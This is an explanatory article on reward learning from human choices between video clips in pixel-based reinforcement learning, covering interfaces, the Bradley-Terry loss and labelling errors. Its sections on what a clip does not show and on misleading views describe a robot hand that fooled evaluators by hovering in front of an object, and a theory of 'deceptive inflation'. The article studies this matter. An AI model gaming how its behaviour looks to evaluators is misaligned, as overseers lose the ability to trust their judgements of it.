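# Learning reward models from human choices between pairs of video clips in pixel-based reinforcement learning

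## An agent that sees only images and has no reward to learn from

Learning a reward from human choices is a way to train an artificial agent when nobody has programmed a measure of success. A person watches two short video clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, a neural network called the reward model learns to score each moment of behaviour. The agent then learns by trial and error to make those scores as high as possible, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they used it to train agents to play Atari games from the screen image, among other tasks.

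### Reinforcement learning in one Atari game

The Atari 2600 is a games console from 1977. Its games run fast in an emulator but are still difficult, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned several dozen of them into a common test for learning programs. In Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the air runs out.

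At each step, the agent receives an observation, which here is an image of the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It responds with an action, one of 18 combinations of joystick position and fire button. The emulator then advances the game and returns the next image. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from observations. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of observations and actions. A short stretch of a trajectory is called a segment, or a clip when a person watches it as video.

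What makes one policy better than another is the reward, a number that arrives after each action. In the Arcade Learning Environment it is typically the change in the score since the previous frame. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. At 0.99, the value Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Looking ahead matters in Seaquest, where surfacing interrupts the shooting but keeps the submarine alive to score more points later. It also makes learning hard, because thousands of steps can separate an action from its consequences, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues pointed out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*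 (2013).

Mnih and colleagues trained a deep network to play seven Atari games from raw pixels. Their agent was pixel-based, whereas a state-based agent would have received exact quantities, such as the coordinates of a submarine and of each torpedo. A single image doesn't show whether a torpedo is travelling left or right, so they gave the network the last four frames at every step. They turned each frame grey and reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels, making the input 28,224 numbers.

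This agent also received a reward separately from the pixels, because somebody had written a routine for each game that finds the score and detects the end of play. Without that reward, the agent can still see and act, but it has no basis for preferring shooting a fish to colliding with one.

### Why the reward is hard to write

Most tasks, unlike games, don't come with a score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. If the sensor is a camera, the function must return a high number when the image shows a clean table. This requires locating the table, distinguishing crumbs from knots in the wood, and determining whether a vase counts as mess. A program that can do this can already recognise a clean table, which is a large part of what the robot has to learn.

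Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the same circular problem. To program a reward, someone must either build the perception system that learning from pixels was supposed to make unnecessary or add sensors to the environment. The problem is easy to miss in a simulator, where the reward program can look up every object's position. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists what researchers had used for real robots: object-detection systems, task-specific rules of thumb for turning pixels into reward, and instruments in every environment. Much of this work is slow and manual, and researchers have to repeat it for each new task.

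Even with perfect object recognition, a programmer would have to decide what to reward. A reward of 1 for a clean table and 0 for anything else gives a robot that moves at random almost nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, such as adding a reward for touching the sponge. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that shaping often makes the reward signal more vulnerable to behaviour that tends to accompany success but has no value of its own. For example, the robot could collect reward by touching the sponge repeatedly without cleaning the table.

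### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

If the goal cannot be programmed, the obvious alternative is for a person to demonstrate the task. The agent can copy the demonstration (imitation learning), or an algorithm can infer from it the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods require someone who can perform the task, which is a poor assumption for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) note in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that imitation also cannot take the agent much beyond the demonstrator's level. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations do not generally determine the reward behind them, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do.

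Giving numerical ratings takes less skill. A person could in principle enter a reward after every action, but an Atari agent may need thousands of hours of play. Rating only a sample of clips and training a network to predict the ratings avoids this problem, but it can be hard to decide whether a clip is a six or a seven, and the same person might rate it differently an hour later. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in simulated robotics. They also compared the two kinds of feedback without people, by fitting the reward model either to the exact reward total of each segment or to comparisons derived from the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither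 kind of feedback was consistently better. The case for comparisons in Atari therefore rests mostly on human consistency, which they reported from experience but did not measure.

To compare two clips, a person only has to recognise the better behaviour. This remains the standard argument for comparisons: *PrefO2O* (2026) calls them often easier to provide than demonstrations, because they need a relative judgement and no precise guidance about actions. But a choice between two clips carries only about one bit of information, and Ibarz and colleagues put the yield at a few hundred bits per hour of human work. A demonstration carries far more, and it also leads the agent to places it would not find by chance. In their experiments on nine Atari games, most of them with a program answering the comparisons, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.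 In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that demands long exploration, comparisons alone produced no progress. A person can only choose among things the agent does, so if the agent never does anything worth preferring, the choices convey little.

### The loop

Christiano and colleagues maintain two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model, written $\hat r$, takes an observation and an action and returns a number. In their Atari experiments, it takes the last four screen images. While the agent plays, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of these numbers, as it would with the game score. Meanwhile, the system picks pairs of segments from the agent's trajectories and sends them to a person, who says which segment in each pair is better. A third process adjusts the reward model to fit the answers. All three processes run at the same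 time, so the agent does not wait for the person.

The underlying assumption is that some reward function $r$ lies behind the person's choices. In the ideal case the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 whenever its rewards add up to more:

$$\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)$$

Here $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions in each segment. People don't always choose the segment with the higher total, so the fitted model turns the difference between the two totals into a probability of choosing each segment. In an Atari game, the score already serves as a suitable function. Experimenters can withhold it from the agent and use it as the ground-truth reward to measure afterwards how well the agent plays. A program, called a synthetic labeller, can also answer the comparisons by looking up the score.

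Christiano and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score in all seven of their Atari games, because a reward model could otherwise learn to read the digits. They also stopped signalling to the agent when it lost a life or a game ended, since those signals would reveal what counts as failure.

Suppose, for example, that the submarine in Seaquest has so far moved at random, and the reward model has trained on a first batch of 500 comparisons of such play. The system then shows a hired contractor two clips, each under two seconds long. The left clip shows the submarine shooting a fish, and the right clip shows a torpedo hitting the submarine. The instructions list shooting fish and enemy submarines as good, and getting hit or running out of air as very bad. They also ask the contractor to judge only what happens in the clip, regardless of how the agent got there. The contractor presses the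 left arrow key, and the system stores a preference label consisting of the two segments, with a weight of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. For a tie, it would have given each segment a weight of one half, and after "can't tell" it would have discarded the pair.

Suppose the reward model's outputs, summed over the 25 steps of each clip, were 0.4 for the left clip and 0.9 for the right, but the person chose the left. Training shifts the network's weights a little so that the left total rises relative to the right. The label does not record why the person chose the left clip. The reason could be the fish or the submarine's position near the top of the screen, and a single comparison cannot separate the two. Many comparisons usually can, but Kaufmann and colleagues, citing work by Tien and colleagues, list as a weakness of the method that each label contains so little information that a model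 may attach reward to something irrelevant.

Meanwhile, the agent has kept playing. It now trains on the revised rewards, and if these favour hits, it learns to shoot more. The clips available for comparison change as a result. They may soon show a submarine that shoots well but runs out of air, a situation that random play seldom produced, and the reward model then begins to learn about air from the contractor's choices.

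The person comparing clips sees very little of the agent's play. An Atari run in the 2017 experiments lasted 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 human comparisons for a run contained 275,000 steps in total, a little over half of one per cent of the run. Ibarz and colleagues later carried out the same process in rounds, training the policy for a while, then collecting labels, then updating the reward model. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) still describes this alternation as typical, although it uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to make the comparisons.

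### Before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning from comparisons to two groups that arrived at it independently in 2011. One group, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, worked on robot swarms, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody can say what reward an individual robot should get. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a robot demonstrates a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against others, and the robot uses the rankings to estimate which new policies are worth trying. They tested the method on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

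The test problems stayed small for some years. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a way of choosing which behaviour to show the expert next, and tested it on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley and on a simulated course of cancer treatment. A program supplied the rankings in place of the expert, and after about 15 of them the method matched inverse reinforcement learning that had started from an expert's demonstration. In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole trajectories with pairs of short snippets, arguing that an expert can take these in more easily. Both snippets in a pair began from the same state. The algorithm inferred a target policy rather than a reward. They tested it on four standard control problems, including balancing a pole and balancing a bicycle,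 again using a program in place of the expert.

All of this work depended on a compact description of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues say that their predecessors relied on hand-coded features. This is true of Wilson and colleagues but not quite true of *APRIL*, in which an algorithm grouped the robot's sensor readings into clusters, described each trajectory by the share of time it spent in each cluster, and learned one weight per cluster. But automatic features of this kind do not scale well either. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) taught Nao, a small humanoid robot, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons with 13 possible states and 24 comparisons with 20 states. They needed 30 comparisons in a grid world of 25 squares, which they attributed to a description that did not capture which squares were adjacent.

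A weighted sum of a screen image's pixel values cannot express "the torpedo hits the submarine", because none of the image's 28,224 numbers means anything by itself, and the same torpedo a little further to the left occupies different pixels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep network that learned its own features from the pixels. They also collected comparisons from real people. They estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier Akrour experiments with less than ten times the human time, because their contractors judged short clips instead of whole trajectories.

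Reward models for language models developed from the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Robotics research has kept the human comparisons more than the per-step rewards. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) still use a person's choices between trajectories or segments, but they update the policy from whole segments because they find that a model trained on segments gives unreliable values for the individual steps within them.

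## Why people give this feedback by watching video clips

People who judge an agent's behaviour rarely look at the input the agent receives. In Walker-walk, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, a state-based agent receives 24 numbers at each step: fourteen for the orientation of its body parts, one for the height of its torso and nine for velocities. A four-legged robot in the same collection of tasks receives 78. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) cuts behaviour into segments of 50 steps, so one Walker-walk segment contains 1,200 numbers. Hardly anyone could tell from those numbers whether the robot was walking or falling over, but it is obvious in an animation of the same 50 steps.

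Video works for almost any agent that moves. A simulator can draw a robot from its joint angles, a camera can film a physical one, and an Atari emulator already produces images. The person watches the clip, while the reward model trains on the observations and actions behind it. For their 2017 robotics experiments, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to watch rendered clips. The reward model, a small network with two layers of 64 units, had to predict the contractors' preferences from the simulator's data, such as positions and velocities.

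*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in anything an agent presents to a person. An exact account of the agent's behaviour is hard to follow, so an account that people can follow has to leave something out. Video is easy to follow but much less exact.

### What the person and the network each receive

With a pixel-based agent, the reward model receives nearly the same information as the person watching the clip. If a contractor rejects a clip because a torpedo hit the submarine, the pixels given to the network show the hit. A state-based reward model instead receives a list of quantities, which may omit what the person reacted to.

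Even in Atari, the reward model's input does not exactly match what people see. The 2017 reward model received greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. The contractors apparently saw colour, because their instructions for Pong mention an orange paddle on the left and a green one for the agent. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, but the change of hue reaches the network only as a change of brightness, if at all.

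The person also judges a longer stretch of play than the reward model uses to score a step. The agent acts on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so a 25-step clip lasts 1.7 seconds. The person watches all of it before answering. The reward model scores each step from only the last four images, about a quarter of a second of play. If the submarine fires at the start of a clip and the torpedo reaches its target a second later, the person connects the two events, but no single input to the network contains both. Christiano and colleagues note that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, could take a whole sequence into account, but they did not use one for Atari.

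The person also remembers other clips and playing the game. But a robot's network may receive information that no viewer has. For example, the image-based agents of Cao and colleagues get a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, along with the gripper's exact position and how far it has opened, which a person watching through the same camera would have to estimate.

### The interface of 2017

In Christiano and colleagues' study, contractors compared pairs of clips on a web page. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key to record a tie and the down key for "can't tell". Robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. They took an average of three to five seconds to answer.

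Before comparing Atari clips, the contractors had to play the game for five minutes. According to the instructions, short clips often don't show what a game is about, especially to somebody who has never played it. The robotics instructions don't include this step, presumably because anyone can see whether a figure is moving to the right.

Contractors had to judge only what happens in the clip, ignoring how many lives the agent had left and which level it had reached, because the reward model attributes each choice entirely to the steps shown. The two clips usually start from different situations, since the system cannot return the game to a chosen state. A contractor who favoured a clip for its advanced level would be crediting its 25 steps with earlier progress.

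Contractors were to treat the agent's performance as average if it was already dead when the clip began, and to count the clip as "definitely bad" if it might contain even one frame of the agent dying. They were to use "can't tell" only when truly confused.

For each task a short guide said what counted as good. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors looked first at whether its centre moved to the right, and used its height only to break a near-tie. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a red dot, and the guide says that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. That sentence has mathematical content. Let $f(d)$ be the reward for one step at distance $d$. For two distances $a$ and $b$, the rule requires

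$$f\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) > \frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2}$$

A penalty proportional to distance would rate the two clips equal. To satisfy the rule, the penalty has to grow faster than the distance.

The contractors applied written criteria by eye rather than simply expressing their own tastes. The criteria could change while the rest of the procedure stayed the same. For the driving game Enduro, one guide favoured passing other cars and another favoured staying level with them. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether people can convey a goal by choosing between clips, but weaker evidence of what an unguided person would convey, because somebody had already put the goal into words.

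### Scores, single frames and longer clips

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because people gave comparisons more consistently, but a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing a reward of 10 with one of 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model can learn how far apart the larger rewards are only if its training data happens to include pairs with values in between. Ibarz and colleagues saw this effect in Seaquest, where the comparisons did not properly convey how much more reward the game gives for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. Numerical scores could have recorded that difference if people had been able to give them reliably.

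Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of clip length by cutting clips to a single step. They did this only on the robotics tasks, since their Atari reward model needs several frames. Performance changed a great deal, and they concluded that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. A synthetic labeller gave the answers, so human eyesight can't explain the difference. Single steps probably require more comparisons because each label covers only one pair of moments instead of dozens.

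Another drawback of still images is that they show human labellers posture but not speed. Labellers following the guide for Cheetah, a running robot, should favour the fastest movement to the right, which they can't judge from a still image.

The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while just to work out what was going on, and with longer ones, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range, because people would have spent too much of their time on shorter clips getting oriented, while longer clips would have taken more time to judge and provided less information per frame. They reached this rule by trying out lengths on their own tasks, so there is no reason to expect their clip length of one or two seconds to suit a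 different task, such as training a robot to fold laundry.

### How much a person can convey in an hour

Ibarz and colleagues estimated the human effort in their 2018 experiments by assuming 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that rate, their full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had assumed a somewhat faster pace, about five hours for 5,000 labels. They estimated that this labelling would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for the day of computing that a run required.

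These speeds fit the estimate of a few hundred bits an hour, because a choice conveys a full bit only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already expects the left clip to win with 90 per cent probability, the answer conveys on average

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Faster clicking cannot raise the yield much, because people still have to watch the clips.

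People also label at an uneven pace, while the agent keeps training. Christiano and colleagues suspected that bursts of labelling had concentrated some of their Atari labels on the narrow range of situations the agent was in at the time. In one robotics run, on Hopper, progress was irregular because a contractor had not followed the usual schedule.

### What a clip does not show

People watching a video clip cannot see how much force a robot uses. The standard versions of the robotics tasks subtract a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but two robots can look alike while one uses much larger torques. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the ground-truth reward, so that their benchmark measured only what the labellers could judge. As a result, the experiments do not show whether clips can teach an agent to move efficiently, which matters on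 a physical robot.

People watching a clip also can't see anything outside the frame. In the Pendulum task the pole could swing out of view, so the guide warned contractors to expect many "can't tells". It told them to prefer a visible pole that had not fallen to one they could not see. The reward model still had the exact position of the hidden pole because it received the simulator's numbers.

A clip also begins and ends at arbitrary moments, so it omits what led up to the scene and what follows from it. The missing consequences need not matter much, because the reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to trace later rewards back to earlier actions. If surfacing saves the submarine, the agent can learn to surface from labels that just mark running out of air as bad. But people find it hard not to guess ahead. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators preferred clips in which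 the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, even though they were told to judge only the visible outcome.

People sometimes cannot make sense of a clip even when it contains everything relevant. Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert with human labels, and they suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. Ibarz and colleagues later found that, over 25 steps, a reward model trained on human labels did not capture distinctions such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, while a model trained on synthetic labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models agreed well with the game's score. The labellers evidently recognised good play in general but missed the detail.

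The best-known failure concerns depth. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017), which announced the work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position and fooled the evaluators. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

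The reward model in this case may have predicted the labels perfectly. The error was in the labels, and more labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced it. Giving the reward model the same images that people saw would not have helped either. If a real grasp and a false one produce the same image, a network that receives only that image must give both the same reward, even if someone labels them correctly.

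### A theory of misleading views

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out in general what happens when people compare behaviour that they see only in part. Let $\vec s$ be the true sequence of states and $G(\vec s)$ its return, meaning the total reward it deserves. The person sees only a sequence of observations $\vec o$, such as a clip, and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about how likely each true sequence is. To this person the clip is worth the average return under that belief:

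$$V(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s)$$

The larger $V(\vec o)$ is relative to $V(\vec o')$, the more likely the person is to prefer $\vec o$. An ordinary reward-learning system ignores the person's beliefs. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns $V$ and treats it as $G$, so the agent maximises how good its behaviour looks.

Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is truly best with one that looks best, when neither is best by both standards. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best must then show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better and the person overrates it by more on average. In *overjustification*, the person underrates it by less on average, but it earns less true return.

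Here is the robot hand example with invented numbers. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0 and looks like a failure, and half of all attempts succeed. A hand hovering in front of the object is worth 0 but looks exactly like a real grasp. When an image looks like a grasp, a trusting viewer assigns a probability of 0.9 that the grasp is real, and a sceptical viewer assigns 0.3. The robot can also turn a grasped object towards the camera. This removes all doubt but takes time, which lowers the value of a success to 0.8.

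| Behaviour | True value | Value to the trusting viewer | Value to the sceptical viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Hover in front of the object | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Try to grasp, then show the grip | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Labels from the trusting viewer train the robot to hover, which is deceptive inflation, while those from the sceptical viewer train it to waste time proving that it has grasped the object, which is overjustification. However suspicious the viewer is, the plain grasp never ranks highest, because hovering produces the ambiguous picture every time and an honest attempt produces it only half the time. Telling labellers to be more careful would therefore not have been enough. OpenAI instead added white lines, which made two situations that had looked the same look different.

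Lang and colleagues prove that correcting for the viewer's beliefs afterwards can fail even if the system knows those beliefs exactly. Comparisons cannot reveal a change to the returns that averages to zero under every belief the person forms. For the trusting viewer, raising the value of hovering by 9 and lowering that of a real grasp by 1 changes the average by 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If no other clip distinguishes the two situations, the labels stay the same, although hovering would now be better than grasping.

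The theory assumes a single person with stable beliefs and a policy with access to the full state, which a pixel-based agent usually lacks. The experiments are small and use a simulated human who reads the log of a program that installs software. The ordinary method missed the best policy in all four settings. A version given the simulated human's beliefs found it in three, once by what Lang and colleagues consider luck. They cite the 2017 robot hand only as an earlier mention of the problem, but its behavior closely fits their definition of deceptive inflation. It arose when trial and error found a pose that people rewarded, which required neither a sophisticated agent nor any intention to deceive.

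### Mistakes that depend on what the clips contain

Labellers also get some answers wrong even when the clips show everything they need. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, whatever the clips contain. Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because people probably make more of them when comparing two almost identical clips than when comparing a running robot with a fallen one.

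Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, model these errors as the probability that a labeller reverses the correct answer for a given pair of clips. Under feature-dependent noise, this probability varies with the clips' content instead of being the same for every pair, as it is under uniform noise. It may rise when the clips are similar, when an important object is barely visible, or when the robots' torques differ in size. The theory behind the torque case is that strong, variable forces, though viewers cannot see them directly, make movement look unstable and hard to judge.

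They simulated such labellers on three locomotion tasks, reversing between 10 and 40 per cent of the answers, and trained the agents with RIME, a method designed to cope with wrong labels. RIME keeps a label that roughly agrees with the reward model's current prediction and reverses one that strongly contradicts it. This works well when errors are scattered at random, since many of them then fall on obvious pairs and stand out, but it doesn't catch errors on pairs where the model's prediction is uncertain.

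The results partly support this. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, structured errors led to lower returns than uniform ones in 83 per cent of the combinations of task and error type. With 40 per cent wrong, the running robot HalfCheetah earned a return of about 309 under uniform errors, but practically nothing when the errors fell on pairs that were both similar in behaviour and close in predicted reward. But many of the smaller differences are well within the variation between the five runs of each experiment, and some structured errors did less harm than uniform ones. Confusing two clips because they resemble each other was often fairly harmless, probably because such clips deserve similar rewards. Errors linked to torque showed no consistent pattern.

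RIME, a method built to handle labelling errors, did not do so reliably. Li and colleagues compared it on HalfCheetah with three methods that do not try to detect bad labels, and RIME was not the best in 94 per cent of the conditions.

No people took part in these experiments, so they measure what effect such errors would have, not how often people make them. For Atari, Ibarz and colleagues observed that between 5 and 10 per cent of labels were mistaken. This overall rate doesn't show which labels are wrong, and Li and colleagues' evidence suggests that can matter as much as the number of errors.

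### Other ways to collect the feedback

Researchers saw early on that a key press conveys little information. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), one of the researchers suggested richer feedback, such as using language or pointing to the parts of the screen that represent good behaviour. Pointing would show whether the person liked the submarine's shot or its position.

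*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface in which a person can mark the important regions of an image with a brush, and the system can pass the marks on as additional information. On the same screen, the person can give ratings with a slider and drag several episodes into order of preference. The person can also stop an episode at a bad decision and enter a better action, or demonstrate the task from the start. Researchers can switch each type of feedback on or off, because the tool is designed for comparing them.

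Ranking four clips can provide more information than comparing two. Four clips have 24 possible orders, so a complete ranking can convey up to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, and it implies an answer for each of the six pairs. Ranking also takes longer than one comparison, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether it provides more information per minute. Metz and colleagues expect the answer to depend on the task, the stage of training, and the person's knowledge and fatigue. They had not yet run a large user study when they presented RLHF-Blender, so their work shows what an interface can offer but not which kind of feedback works best.

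Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people compare groups of clips. They object that in the usual procedure the system chooses every pair and the person never gets an overview. Their program aligns the agent's behaviours in time, measures how similar they are, and arranges them in a tree drawn as a circle. The person selects two branches, watches the videos in each, moves any that don't belong, and says which group comes closer to the goal. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, and coloured lines mark those already made.

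In a simulation study on six robotics tasks, comparing groups of clips raised the final return by 69 per cent over comparing pairs. In a separate evaluation, experts recorded 87 per cent more preferences with groups than with pairs. However, one decision about two groups can generate many labels, and if the clips within each group are nearly alike, those labels add little information beyond a single one. The higher return is better evidence that the feedback was useful, although it comes from simulation. The program groups behaviours by joint angles and positions, which is an obstacle to using it with pixel-based agents. Kompatscher and colleagues say that their approach would work with images given a suitable measure of distance between videos.

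Cao and colleagues kept the two clips side by side but displayed each clip's total reward above it, apparently calculated with the benchmark's own reward function. In their experiment, five volunteers made 400 comparisons in all to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window. The volunteers had a short practice round and instructions to avoid ties, and they could consult the reward totals when they didn't know which clip was better.

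Showing the reward as a number above each clip may influence the labels considerably. The number is easy to compare and looks authoritative, so an uncertain volunteer has good reason to follow it. It would have the most effect on close pairs, where people would otherwise declare a tie or make mistakes. On those pairs the volunteer partly acts as a synthetic labeller, and the labels are cleaner than they would have been without the number. Outside a benchmark the number would not exist, since people give this kind of feedback because nobody has a reward function.

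Cao and colleagues reply that the number served only as a tiebreaker. They show a pair of clips and report that, in comparisons of this kind, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. This is good evidence that the volunteers did not follow the number blindly, but it does not show how often they used it to decide difficult pairs. Measuring that would require a second group of volunteers to label the same clips without the number.

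## How a choice between two clips becomes a reward function

Most of these interfaces store two segments and a label for the preferred one. The reward model has to learn from a few thousand such records to predict a reward for every step of play, even though people never scored individual steps. Christiano and colleagues train the network to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

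### From two totals to a probability

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the totals of the reward model's outputs over the two segments:

$$S_1=\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t),\qquad S_2=\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)$$

Every step in a clip counts equally. This assumes the person does not care when in the clip something happens. Ibarz and colleagues score only the images, because adding the action did not improve their results.

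To get from totals to choices, suppose that each clip has a positive strength, and that the person picks a clip with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. A total can be negative, so it cannot serve as the strength itself, but its exponential can:

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its second form shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the totals. Elo ratings in chess likewise use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

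Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 1.2 for the left clip and 0.4 for the right. The gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 that the person chooses the left clip. The probability would be 0.5 if the totals were equal and 0.95 if the gap were 3.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly such a probability fits the label. With weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ on the two clips, and $P$ for the probability of choosing clip 1, it is

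$$\text{loss}=-\mu_1\ln P-\mu_2\ln(1-P)$$

If the person chose the left clip, the weights are 1 and 0, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If they chose the right clip, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Minimising the sum of these losses over all labels maximises the probability that the network assigns to the full set of recorded choices.

### What one label changes

The derivative of the loss gives the direction in which a label moves the rewards. For any step in clip 1 it is

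$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}=P-\mu_1$$

and for any step in clip 2 it has the opposite sign. Training moves against the derivative. In the example, a choice of the left clip pushes the output for each of its 25 steps up with a strength of 0.31, and the output for each step on the right down with the same strength. A choice of the right clip, which the model thought less likely, would push in the other direction with a strength of 0.69. A label that the model already predicts with near certainty changes almost nothing.

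These 50 outputs all depend on the same weights, so the network cannot change them separately. Raising the output for an image of a submarine hitting a fish also raises it for similar images, including those from play that nobody labelled, so a few thousand labels can provide rewards for 50 million steps.

### Ties and "can't tell"

For a tie, the weights are equal and the derivative becomes $P-0.5$. In the example this is 0.19, so training would lower the predicted rewards for the left clip's steps and raise those for the right clip's until the two totals were equal. The loss would then be at its minimum for a tie, which is ln 2 (0.693) rather than zero because a perfect prediction gives each clip a probability of one half.

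Ties are common when rewards are rare, because two clips in which nothing happens are equally good. Christiano and colleagues found that ties still give the reward model a good deal of information as long as they are not too frequent. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where most play earns nothing, a high proportion of the labels were ties, so few distinguished good play from bad.

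Unlike a tie, a "can't tell" carries no judgement about value. In the Pendulum task, a person may give this answer because the pole has swung out of the picture. If the system stored each "can't tell" as a tie, it would train the network to give the clip with the unseen pole the same total predicted reward as the clip it was paired with, whether that clip showed a balanced pole or a fallen one. Dropping the pair loses one label but avoids training on this false information.

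The loss is an imperfect measure of the learned reward's quality. Ibarz and colleagues compared it with the lowest value possible given the share of ties, and in Enduro it stayed at more than four times that value. The game awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so nearly identical clips often differed by a point. The synthetic labeller then chose one clip where a person would probably have declared a tie. The reward model failed to predict many of these choices, but it learned to give crashes lower reward, and the agent drove well.

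### Allowing for wrong answers

According to the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes practically disappear as the gap grows. At a gap of 10, the person should choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. But people also press the wrong key or look away, and the obviousness of the answer does not prevent that. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for one random answer in ten covers such slips. Half of the random answers fall on each clip, which gives

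$$P' = 0.9P+0.05$$

The correction changes the 0.69 in the example only slightly, to 0.67. It matters when a label contradicts a confident prediction. In the table, "push" is how strongly the label moves each step's reward. For the plain loss it is $1-P$, where $P$ is now the probability of the clip the person chose. For the corrected loss it is $0.9P(1-P)/(0.9P+0.05)$.

| Total of the chosen clip | Plain loss | Corrected loss | Plain push | Corrected push |
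|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 higher | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 lower | 1.17 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 5 lower | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 lower | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

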